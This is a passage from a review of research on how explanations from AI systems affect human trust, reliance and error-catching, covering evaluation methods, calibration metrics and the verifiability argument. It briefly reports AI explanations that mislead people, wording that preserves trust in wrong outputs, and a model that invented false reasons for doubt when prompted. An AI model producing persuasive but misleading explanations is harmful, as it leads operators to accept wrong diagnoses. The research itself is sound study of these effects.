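A standard significance test on SAGE's lead over each rival gave p < 0.001. Kang and colleagues advise against relying on it, because the test treats the 250 pairs of ratings as independent when they come from ten people who all rated the same 25 samples. An evaluator who likes long reports, for example, will favour the system with longer reports on all 25 samples. A safer calculation counts each evaluator once. Nine of the ten gave SAGE the higher overall mean, and the tenth gave a tie. Excluding the tie, the probability that all nine would lean the same way if evaluators had no real preference is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. People like these evaluators therefore very probably prefer SAGE's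 reports on these 25 samples, but it is less certain that they would on other samples.

### Separating helpful from misleading

Helpfulness ratings have a more basic flaw, because a reader who has been fooled by an explanation will also find it helpful. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* by asking one more question.

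Their detector, CONVAD, inspects photographs of manufactured products. It first estimates how strongly each concept on a list, such as "hole" or "visible ink", applies to the photograph, and then computes an anomaly score from those estimates alone. Concept j contributes

δⱼ = wⱼ × ĉⱼ,

where ĉⱼ is the estimate for the concept and wⱼ is a weight the model learned in training. The explanation ranks the concepts by the size of their contributions, so it is faithful by design. The exception is about one case in ten, where a second part of the system that compares image features determines the result. But if CONVAD wrongly detects a hole, its explanation will faithfully report a hole that isn't there.

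CONVAD is a classifier, though its developers used generative models to label its training images and create artificial defects. The study compared it with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, two vision-language models that explain their verdicts in prose. The participants were 32 graduate students and researchers, who were not required to have experience of industrial inspection. They gave 582 responses in total. For each response, they saw a photograph with a system's verdict and explanation, then judged whether the verdict appeared correct and whether the explanation was helpful. The people running the study knew which verdicts were correct and could sort the responses accordingly.

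An explanation that the participant found at least partly helpful counted as effective if they judged the verdict correctly and as misleading if they judged it wrongly. An explanation counted as useless if the participant was unsure or found it unhelpful.

| Share of responses | CONVAD | Anomaly-OV | AnomalyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully helpful | 55.6% | 59.2% | 33.2% |
| Effective | 73.5% | 60.7% | 33.2% |
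| Misleading | 3.1% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Useless | 23.5% | 27.6% | 48.4% |

Anomaly-OV ranks first for outright helpfulness, slightly ahead of CONVAD, but its explanations misled people almost four times as often as CONVAD's. Among explanations that weren't useless, 4% of CONVAD's misled the participant, compared with 16% of Anomaly-OV's and 36% of AnomalyGPT's. The helpfulness rating alone can't reveal this, because a participant can rate an explanation "helpful" whether it helps them find a crack or persuades them to accept the cracked part. How often explanations mislead is clearly the more relevant measure for premise 3, which requires trust to follow correctness.

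The misleading share still doesn't isolate the quality of the explanations. The three systems made mistakes at different rates, and a system that is seldom wrong has few chances to mislead people. Suppose two systems' explanations each convince half of the people who see a wrong verdict, and nobody doubts a right one. If the first system is wrong on 6% of images and the second on 24%, their misleading shares will be 3% and 12%, even though their explanations are equally deceptive. Separating the two effects would require reporting the misleading share for wrong verdicts only.

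Stropeni and colleagues describe a misleading explanation as one that convinced the user to trust a wrong prediction, but their formula also counts people who rejected a correct one. In a factory, one of these errors lets a defect through and the other discards a good part. The three systems also explained mostly different images, and Anomaly-OV had no heatmap to show where the defect was. Nobody judged the verdicts without an explanation. Some defects are obvious in the photograph, so some of the "effective" explanations may have added nothing.

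### Language models as judges

Having people grade explanations is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead, as Padín Torrente and colleagues did for their network alerts. The model's grades are useful only if they match the grades people would have given or what is true.

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, with 38 people, mostly researchers and students, as judges of explanations. A small neural network classified iris flowers into two species by their measurements. The judges saw either feature scores from LIME, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation. They named the species, then rated the explanation on five statements about whether it was understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy.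 Each model answered 38 times to match the number of people.

Neither model's understandability ratings differed significantly from people's for either kind of explanation. On the other four ratings, GPT-4o's were close to people's for LIME but not for the similar flowers, and the reverse was true for Mistral's. A researcher who had compared GPT-4o with people only on LIME would have wrongly concluded that it could replace human raters.

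GPT-4o's 38 answers also varied so little that they were closer to one opinion than to 38. The F statistic, which compares the differences between explanations with the differences among a judge's own answers, was above 5,000 for each of GPT-4o's ratings and below 30 for each of the people's. GPT-4o rated having an explanation very differently from having none, but its accuracy in naming the species didn't differ significantly between the two, whereas people's did.

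Both models are now old, and newer ones may match people better. But every explanation in the study pointed to the right species, so the results can't show whether a judge would notice a wrong explanation, which is a judge's main purpose in evaluating explanations of anomalies.

Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models, then used GPT-5 as a judge to search 3,073 of the resulting traces for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. These include inventing evidence, getting the order of events wrong, and settling on one cause too early (anchoring). The researchers had developed the list from 170 diagnoses, most of which a person and a language model labelled in parallel. This approach probably works better than asking a judge for a score from 1 to 5, because each label has a definition and the judge has to cite evidence from the trace.

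To check the labels, two of the researchers independently reviewed 30 traces, and they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 80% agreement, a kappa of 0.92 means that the labels agreed 98.4% of the time.

This is very high, but Riddell and colleagues don't make clear whether it compares the two researchers with each other or with GPT-5. If it compares the researchers, it shows that people can apply the definitions consistently but doesn't show that GPT-5 does. The sample is also about 1% of the judged traces. A random sample of 30 would miss a failure that occurs in one trace in 50 more often than not, so the check is weak evidence about the rarer labels. These limits matter because automatic labels can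 depend heavily on the method, as they did in Young's hint test.

The labels predict wrong answers. When GPT-5 flagged anchoring, stalled or repetitive reasoning, arbitrary selection of evidence, or failure to revise a belief, the diagnosis was at least 45% less likely to be correct than when the flag was absent. A tool could warn operators about flagged traces before anyone acts on the diagnosis.

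Two other failures, weak evidence and mistaking the component that shows a symptom for its source, were associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring method. Each model had to give three hypotheses, and a run counted as correct if any was right, so a model could be right with its first hypothesis and still be flagged for padding out the third. Counting flaws alone is therefore a poor way to grade a trace.

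### When ratings favour the wrong explanation

The strongest reason to doubt ratings comes from an experiment on the fat content of food. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online workers photographs of meals and the decisions of a simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time. Inductive explanations of these decisions showed four other meals that the AI identified as similar, and deductive explanations listed the main ingredients it recognised.

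In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about each meal. This was a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. Participants trusted the AI more when it gave inductive explanations, and 62% said they would prefer to use that version, but their predictions were equally accurate with both versions.

In the second experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether each meal exceeded a given share of fat, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation. This time they trusted the AI more with deductive explanations, and 63% preferred that version, so a company that had relied on the proxy task would have chosen the explanations its users liked less.

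A company that relied on the ratings from the real task would have made a worse mistake by choosing the deductive explanations, which people preferred. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with deductive explanations and 63% of the time with inductive ones. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either kind. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

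They suspect that the cause is mental effort. People asked to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, but people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. An interview study with 11 people supports this. Participants did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them read the explanations more carefully, and most preferred the inductive kind, as in the proxy task.

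The figures come from a simulated AI and a plate of food, so they may not carry over to operators, who are professionals with a lot at stake. But the proposed mechanism should apply at least as strongly to an analyst with less than a minute per alert. The people who rated LogSemFuse and SAGE were there to read explanations, so what they did was closer to the proxy task than to working a night shift.

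In this experiment, the ratings did correctly show that having an explanation was better than having none. People trusted the AI more when it gave either kind of explanation than when it gave none, and they also made more correct decisions, 74% compared with 68%. But the ratings did not correctly show which of the two kinds was better, and developers of operators' tools mostly use ratings to make that choice.

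## How explanations change trust and reliance

According to premise 3, operators who understand an explanation will trust the model when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. To test this, researchers can ask people how much they trust a system or watch what they do with its advice. The two methods can produce opposite results. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals, people reported more trust in the AI with the explanations that led them to make more mistakes.

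### Trust and reliance

In a 2004 article on automation that many later studies build on, Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An operator who blocks an address because the tool recommended it has relied on the tool, even if they don't trust it.

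Studies often use the word "trust" for both trust and reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments that each set out to measure trust. In one, Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a model's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that people followed it more often when given explanations. In the other, Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions, and found that explaining the algorithm made no difference to their trust. These results are compatible because the first experiment measured reliance, while the second measured trust.

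Trust and reliance can occur separately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Similarly, an operator may follow a tool they distrust because they have no time to check it. Another may trust a tool in general but overrule its warning about a server because they know a colleague is testing that server. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task among the other influences on reliance. They also cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

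*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measured trust and reliance in the same people. Participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe the system correlated with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), but accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Participants who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report more trust, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less. This correlation doesn't show whether sceptics are more likely to check the evidence or checking it makes people sceptical. Either way, a company that chose its tool by trust scores might pick the one whose users check the evidence least.

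### Calibration and discrimination

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system actually performs. This is easiest to test if people state their trust as a probability that the system is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|.

To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort N judgements into bins Bₘ by the confidence people stated. For each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence, conf(Bₘ), and the share of the system's answers that were right, acc(Bₘ). The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of judgements in each bin.

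Suppose a tool gives the right verdict on 14 of 20 alerts, and an operator estimates a 70% chance that each verdict is right. All 20 estimates fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the error is zero and the operator's trust is perfectly calibrated. But that trust does not help the operator identify the tool's six mistakes.

Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An operator who always reports 70% confidence scores 0.5, if ties count as half.

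Premise 3 requires discrimination because it concerns trust in one output rather than another. A vendor could calibrate operators' overall trust without any explanation by displaying the tool's accuracy on the screen.

### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by having people decide twice, once before they see the AI's advice and once after. Without the first decision, a researcher can't tell whether someone who ends up with the AI's answer was persuaded by it or already agreed. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out, the two measures are

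relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched) / (cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person held firm) / (cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong).

Suppose the operator with the 20 alerts has to judge whether each is real or a false alarm, and keeps their first verdict whenever the tool agrees with it.

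| | Operator first right | Operator first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (14 alerts) | 8 | 6, of which the operator switches on 4 |
| Tool wrong (6 alerts) | 4, of which the operator holds firm on 1 | 2 |

Relative AI reliance is 4/6, or 0.67, and relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 0.25. The operator would have been right on 8 + 4 = 12 alerts without the tool and is right on 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 with it. The tool has helped, but following it on every alert would have given 14 correct answers. An operator who switched only when the tool was right would reach 18, missing only the two alerts that both got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues call it complementary team performance when a person and an AI do better together than either would alone.

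A simpler measure makes this operator look much better. Their final verdict matched the tool's on 12 of the 14 alerts where the tool was right, or 86%. But on eight of those 12, they had reached the same verdict before seeing the tool's.

The example also shows how an explanation can improve accuracy without improving the operator's judgement. Suppose it makes the operator 25 percentage points more likely to switch to the tool's verdict in every disagreement, whoever is right. On average this adds 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 right verdicts and loses 0.25 × 4 = 1, a net gain of 0.5. The operator is no better at recognising the tool's errors, and accuracy rises only because the tool is right in most disagreements. The same explanation would lower accuracy if the tool were wrong in most of them.

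The two measures are hard to apply to operators' daily work because few operators write down a verdict before they read the tool's. Requiring them to do so may change how they use its advice.

Schemmer and colleagues also point out that judging advice case by case makes sense only if the AI's errors follow a pattern that a person could notice. If the errors are completely random, the best policy is to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often, and no explanation can improve on that.

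### More following, but not better overruling

Schemmer and colleagues tested the effect of explanations with 200 participants. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), the explanations affected whether people accepted good advice from the AI (relative AI reliance) but had no significant effect on whether they resisted bad advice (relative self-reliance).

Some explanations appear to make it harder for people to resist an AI's wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list important features with explanations that include similar examples. Relative AI reliance was higher with examples than with features alone (confidence interval 0.3% to 32.9%), but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation (confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6%). Both effects could be anything from trivial to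 large. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people shown examples coped better with the AI's errors than people shown a list of ingredients. A vendor therefore can't assume that an explanation style that worked on one task will be safe on another.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of adding plain-language explanations to the advice of an AI that combines several kinds of input. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But people overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The improvement resembles the gain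 of half an alert in the constructed case, and the paper warns against taking it as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two losses in how people use AI advice. One comes from following the advice too often or too seldom overall, and the other from failing to tell which advice to follow. The paper reanalyzed an online experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and found that explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. Participants already lost little by following the AI too often or too seldom, so explanations had little room to improve this. Most of the possible improvement was in telling when the AI was likely to be right and when it was likely to be wrong.

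The wider literature is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour. It classed the effect of the interventions, which include explanations, as positive in seven experiments, negative in five and unclear in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22. Experienced operators might do better than these results suggest, because they may know enough to overrule a tool where a novice can't, or worse, because they have a queue of alerts waiting and the novices didn't.

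### Longer text and more confident text

Language models can easily attach a fluent explanation to every output. Steyvers and colleagues studied how these explanations affect people's confidence in the answers. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered questions and explained their answers. Then 301 people in the United States, recruited online, estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects such as physics and history, and the short-answer questions were trivia.

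The models' explanations left out some of the information the models had about whether their answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers, or to the statement that its answer was true. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did less well, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60.

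On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This finding is less certain, because the researchers chose questions spread fairly evenly over levels of model confidence, and the models were right only about half the time. Anyone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

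In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations in three lengths and three degrees of certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind gave no reasons and only stated the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer the longer its explanation was, but the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for this was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

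The wording had a more useful effect, as people gave lower estimates when the text expressed doubt. To see what would happen if that doubt matched the model's own confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the existing judgements, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match. Both calibration and discrimination were better in this subset than with the ordinary explanations.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. They gave the model's answer in 82% of responses. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has another way to find the right one. Operators often do. For example, if a tool's answer about a cooling pump is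 worded as uncertain, the operator can read a second gauge. Matched wording might therefore help operators more than it helped these participants, though this experiment can't show that.

A vendor who tries this risks getting invented doubts if it asks the model to argue for its uncertainty. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When prompted to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a control room, the same kind of prompt could produce a false reason to doubt a correct diagnosis. A plain statement of confidence avoids this, provided the confidence score is reliable for the company's own alerts.

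Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing the Reasoning* how little text it takes to influence people. They gave 68 online participants a language model's answers and step-by-step reasoning for factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Some versions ended with an extra sentence expressing certainty or doubt about the reasoning.

| Last sentence of the reasoning | Trust in the information (1–5) | Answers accepted |
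|---|---|---|
| Expresses certainty | 4.14 | 96% |
| None | 3.97 | 91% |
| Expresses doubt | 3.75 | 84% |

The researchers assigned these sentences, so they carried no information about whether the model was right. Likewise, an operator who sees "I am confident in this diagnosis" can't tell how likely the diagnosis is to be right unless the vendor has tied the phrase to a measured probability.

Sun and colleagues also planted errors in half of the reasoning. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning, and their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81. Accepting an answer with flawed reasoning was not necessarily a mistake, because the answer could still be correct. In the published example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast.

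### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether reasoning traces and their summaries help people solve problems. They recruited 559 people in the United States online and gave them ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, along with a chat window for consulting a language model. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the models answered only five of the ten correctly.

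| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between answers and summaries is cleaner because the same model produced both. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points on a five-point scale but didn't change performance. The extra trust wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after all ten problems, so it can't show whether they trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones, and nobody knows what score a model that is right half the time deserves. But participants didn't solve more problems with summaries, as they should have if the summaries had helped them recognise the model's errors.

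People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. The length of the traces may be why, and some participants complained about it, but this group also differed in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 shows only summaries, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. The two models scored equally on the ten problems but may have written differently. The button was another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues expected it to encourage people to think for themselves.

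Participants' accounts of how they worked suggest how the traces might have done harm. In the full-trace group, 35% described taking their answers mainly from the model, versus 28% in the summary group. Only 21% described working out their own answer and comparing it with the model's, versus 29% in the summary group. These differences fit the idea that a long trace encourages people to let the model do the work, but the change of model could also have caused them. Operators can reasonably conclude little more than that a summary may make a tool more agreeable without making its users more accurate.

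### Text added to charts

An operator's tool may instead use a language model to explain a chart of attributions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts explaining the behaviour of machine-learning models for tasks such as predicting credit risk or finding defects on circuit boards. The charts came from SHAP, LIME and similar methods. Each person saw every chart with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that was given the chart as an image.

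After each chart, participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" and their trust in the prediction on a scale from 1 to 5. The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96, a gain of 0.35, and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01, a gain of 0.26 before rounding. Both rose most for people who seldom used explanation tools. The gain in perceived understanding was largest, at 0.53, for the chart of circuit board defects, the chart closest to an operator's work.

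Truss and colleagues did not measure whether the extra trust was deserved. Participants answered no questions testing their understanding and did not have to accept or reject a prediction.

The prompt also required GPT-5.6 Sol to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit board therefore stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and defective boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. People who saw only the chart did not get this figure. It is a reasonable ground for trusting heatmaps in general, but it does not show whether the model was right about this board. Some of the gain in trust may therefore come from favourable publicity in the explanation.

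### Fluency or understanding

Truss and colleagues found that 0.24 points of the 0.26-point gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that the text may have given people a real grasp of the chart, or may have sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding. Their analysis can't show which is right. Each person rated trust and understanding at the same moment, so a generally good impression of the text would raise both ratings.

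If explanations affect trust by helping people understand why an output is right or wrong, trust should rise for right outputs and fall for wrong ones. If they affect trust through fluency, meaning how easy they are to read, trust should rise for both, and length and tone should matter even when they carry no information.

Fluency explains most of the evidence better. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants became more confident as the text grew longer, but no better at picking out wrong answers. In Sun and colleagues' study, a single sentence that claimed certainty without supporting it influenced participants. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no sign that explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated the interaction as more interesting and exciting overestimated their own scores more, and that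 trust did not reliably help predict overestimation once the analysis accounted for those ratings. But ratings of trust and interest were closely correlated (r = 0.65), so their separate effects are hard to establish.

Trust depends on more than fluency, since Sun and colleagues' participants trusted answers less when the reasoning contained an error. Several said that they had checked the steps and become wary when the reasoning did not match the answer. At least some people therefore read explanations for content, and a visible mistake can lower their trust, as it should. But an explanation of a wrong diagnosis need not contain a visible mistake. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that explanations can be worded to preserve people's trust in wrong outputs.

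Even an operator who perfectly understood the explanation of the cooling pump's alert would have a good reason to believe a wrong diagnosis. This operator would get full marks on a comprehension test and report more trust on a questionnaire, and Truss and colleagues' first reading would correctly explain the increase.

An organisation could test which effect its own tool has by collecting past alerts whose causes are now known, including some the tool misdiagnosed, and having operators judge the tool's diagnoses with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises acceptance of wrong diagnoses about as much as right ones, it is making the tool more persuasive without helping operators tell the two apart.

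## Which explanations help people catch errors

Long, fluent explanations raise people's trust in both right and wrong answers, so length and fluency don't help an operator catch a wrong diagnosis. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets people check the answer, and that this is why so many experiments with explanations found no benefit.

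### The verifiability argument

The argument takes a premise about effort from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022).

A person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone only if the person accepts the AI's right answers more readily than its wrong ones.

Premise B: The person can do this only if they can tell, in the case at hand, whether the answer is right.

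Premise C: People check an answer only if checking takes much less effort than solving the problem themselves.

Premise D: Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which makes the answer no easier to check.

Conclusion: Most explanations do not improve decisions.

Finding a way out of a maze may take minutes of trial and error, but if an AI draws a path, anyone can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't make the AI's answer this easy to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects at length but concludes that the film was terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words may have determined the classification, but a reader can't tell from them that it is wrong.

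If people can check perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Someone who accepts the answers that pass the check, and otherwise solves the problem alone, is right with probability

a + (1 − a) × h,

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's own. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI is right about only 10% of images and the person about 80%, and together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

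Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and in 21 of these the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, they did better than either alone, but they also did so without the explanation, when people saw only a recommendation and a confidence score.

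The perfect match is somewhat suspicious because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were public. Two of the tasks were multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written arguments as the explanation. Fok and Weld count one as checkable and the other as not, but the only difference visible in their list is that the arguments in the checkable task were interactive.

The pattern fits an observation in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) that earlier studies found gains from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the human and the team. In those studies, people would have been more accurate if they had deferred to the AI.

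The argument isn't true by definition, because either premise C or premise D could easily have been false. It can look self-evident, as Fok and Weld concede, because people who can find out whether an answer is right will of course do better. For operators, premise D seems to be true of only some sentences in an explanation. "Pressure contributed 69% of the score" doesn't help an operator find out whether the gauge is broken, but an operator can quickly check "the backup job still uses a deleted account" by looking at a configuration file.

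### Where checking falls short

Even a good check can often refute only the explanation, not the conclusion it supports. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, an operator who finds that the backup job uses a valid account has refuted the explanation, but the failed login may still be harmless for some other reason.

Checking is also harder when the question is which of several answers is best. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They expect that showing the path to one exit would not help much, since the other two might be nearer, but that showing the shortest path to each would. Diagnosis usually requires this kind of comparison. Evidence that fits a backup job may fit an intruder equally well, so a tool that shows evidence only for the cause it suggests does not give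 operators enough to compare the two.

Explanations can also expose an error without proving what the right answer is. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, for two reasons. An AI often makes a wrong decision on credible grounds, as with the film review, so there is no obvious flaw. And sometimes the explanation is wrong but the answer is right, so the reader may reject a correct answer. Even a reader who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time.

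Operators cannot check some outputs before they have to act on them. If a tool predicts that a disk will fail this week, no explanation can show whether the prediction is right before the week is over.

Fok and Weld regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to a single decision, but accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how it will perform on new cases.

### The cost of checking

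Suppose an operator needs 20 minutes to diagnose a fault unaided, and the tool's diagnosis is right 70% of the time. If the explanation takes 2 minutes to check, the operator spends 2 minutes on every fault and another 20 on the 30% that fail the check, for an average of 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes to check, the average is 21 minutes, and the operator would do better to ignore the tool. In general, checking saves time only if

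c < a × s,

where c is the time to check, a the tool's accuracy and s the time to solve the problem alone. Accepting every diagnosis unread takes no time at all, so a tired operator has a third option that always looks cheap.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh these options, perhaps without noticing, and that over-reliance is a choice rather than a fixed mental weakness. This would explain many disappointing results. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, for example, judging a list of ingredients takes about as much effort as judging the photograph.

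Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how explanations affect over-reliance on AI in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions it also highlighted a path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In the first experiment, people who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong ones when the mazes were larger. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no notable difference in the 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. The researchers had expected it to help in the 25-by-25 mazes too.

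Their other experiments varied how much effort checking took and how well it was rewarded. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", are harder to follow than a line. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. An organisation could encourage more checking by making checks quicker or by making errors matter more to the person who approves the diagnosis.

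Mazes are unusual because every wrong explanation contains a visible violation of the rules. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the violation hard to miss. Ordinary software could do something similar for an operator by comparing each factual claim in an explanation with the raw data. It would have flagged the claim that the cooling pump's motor current was low, since the reading was at its usual level. But it can't flag a false conclusion drawn from true readings, and an explanation with that kind of error may contain no visible violation.

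### Sources and visible contradictions

Language models can link to their sources so that users can check their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

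| Share of participants who gave Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased it for right answers and reduced it for wrong ones. The last column matters most for operators' tools, which often supply explanations and sources together. When people saw both, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone, so the explanation seems to cancel most of the sources' benefit. Participants still rated these responses as the best justified.

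The explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

Participants in this experiment scored close to chance. Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, they were correct 44.5% of the time with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both, while guessing would score 50%. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. An operator who knows the plant would be more accurate to begin with.

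Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were correct in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes instead of 1.08), and a first-tier analyst doesn't have that much time.

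A contradiction within an explanation is easier to check for because the reader needs no other source. ChatGPT contradicted itself in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. In one, it affirmed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those without. The contradictions arose by accident and on only three questions, so those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

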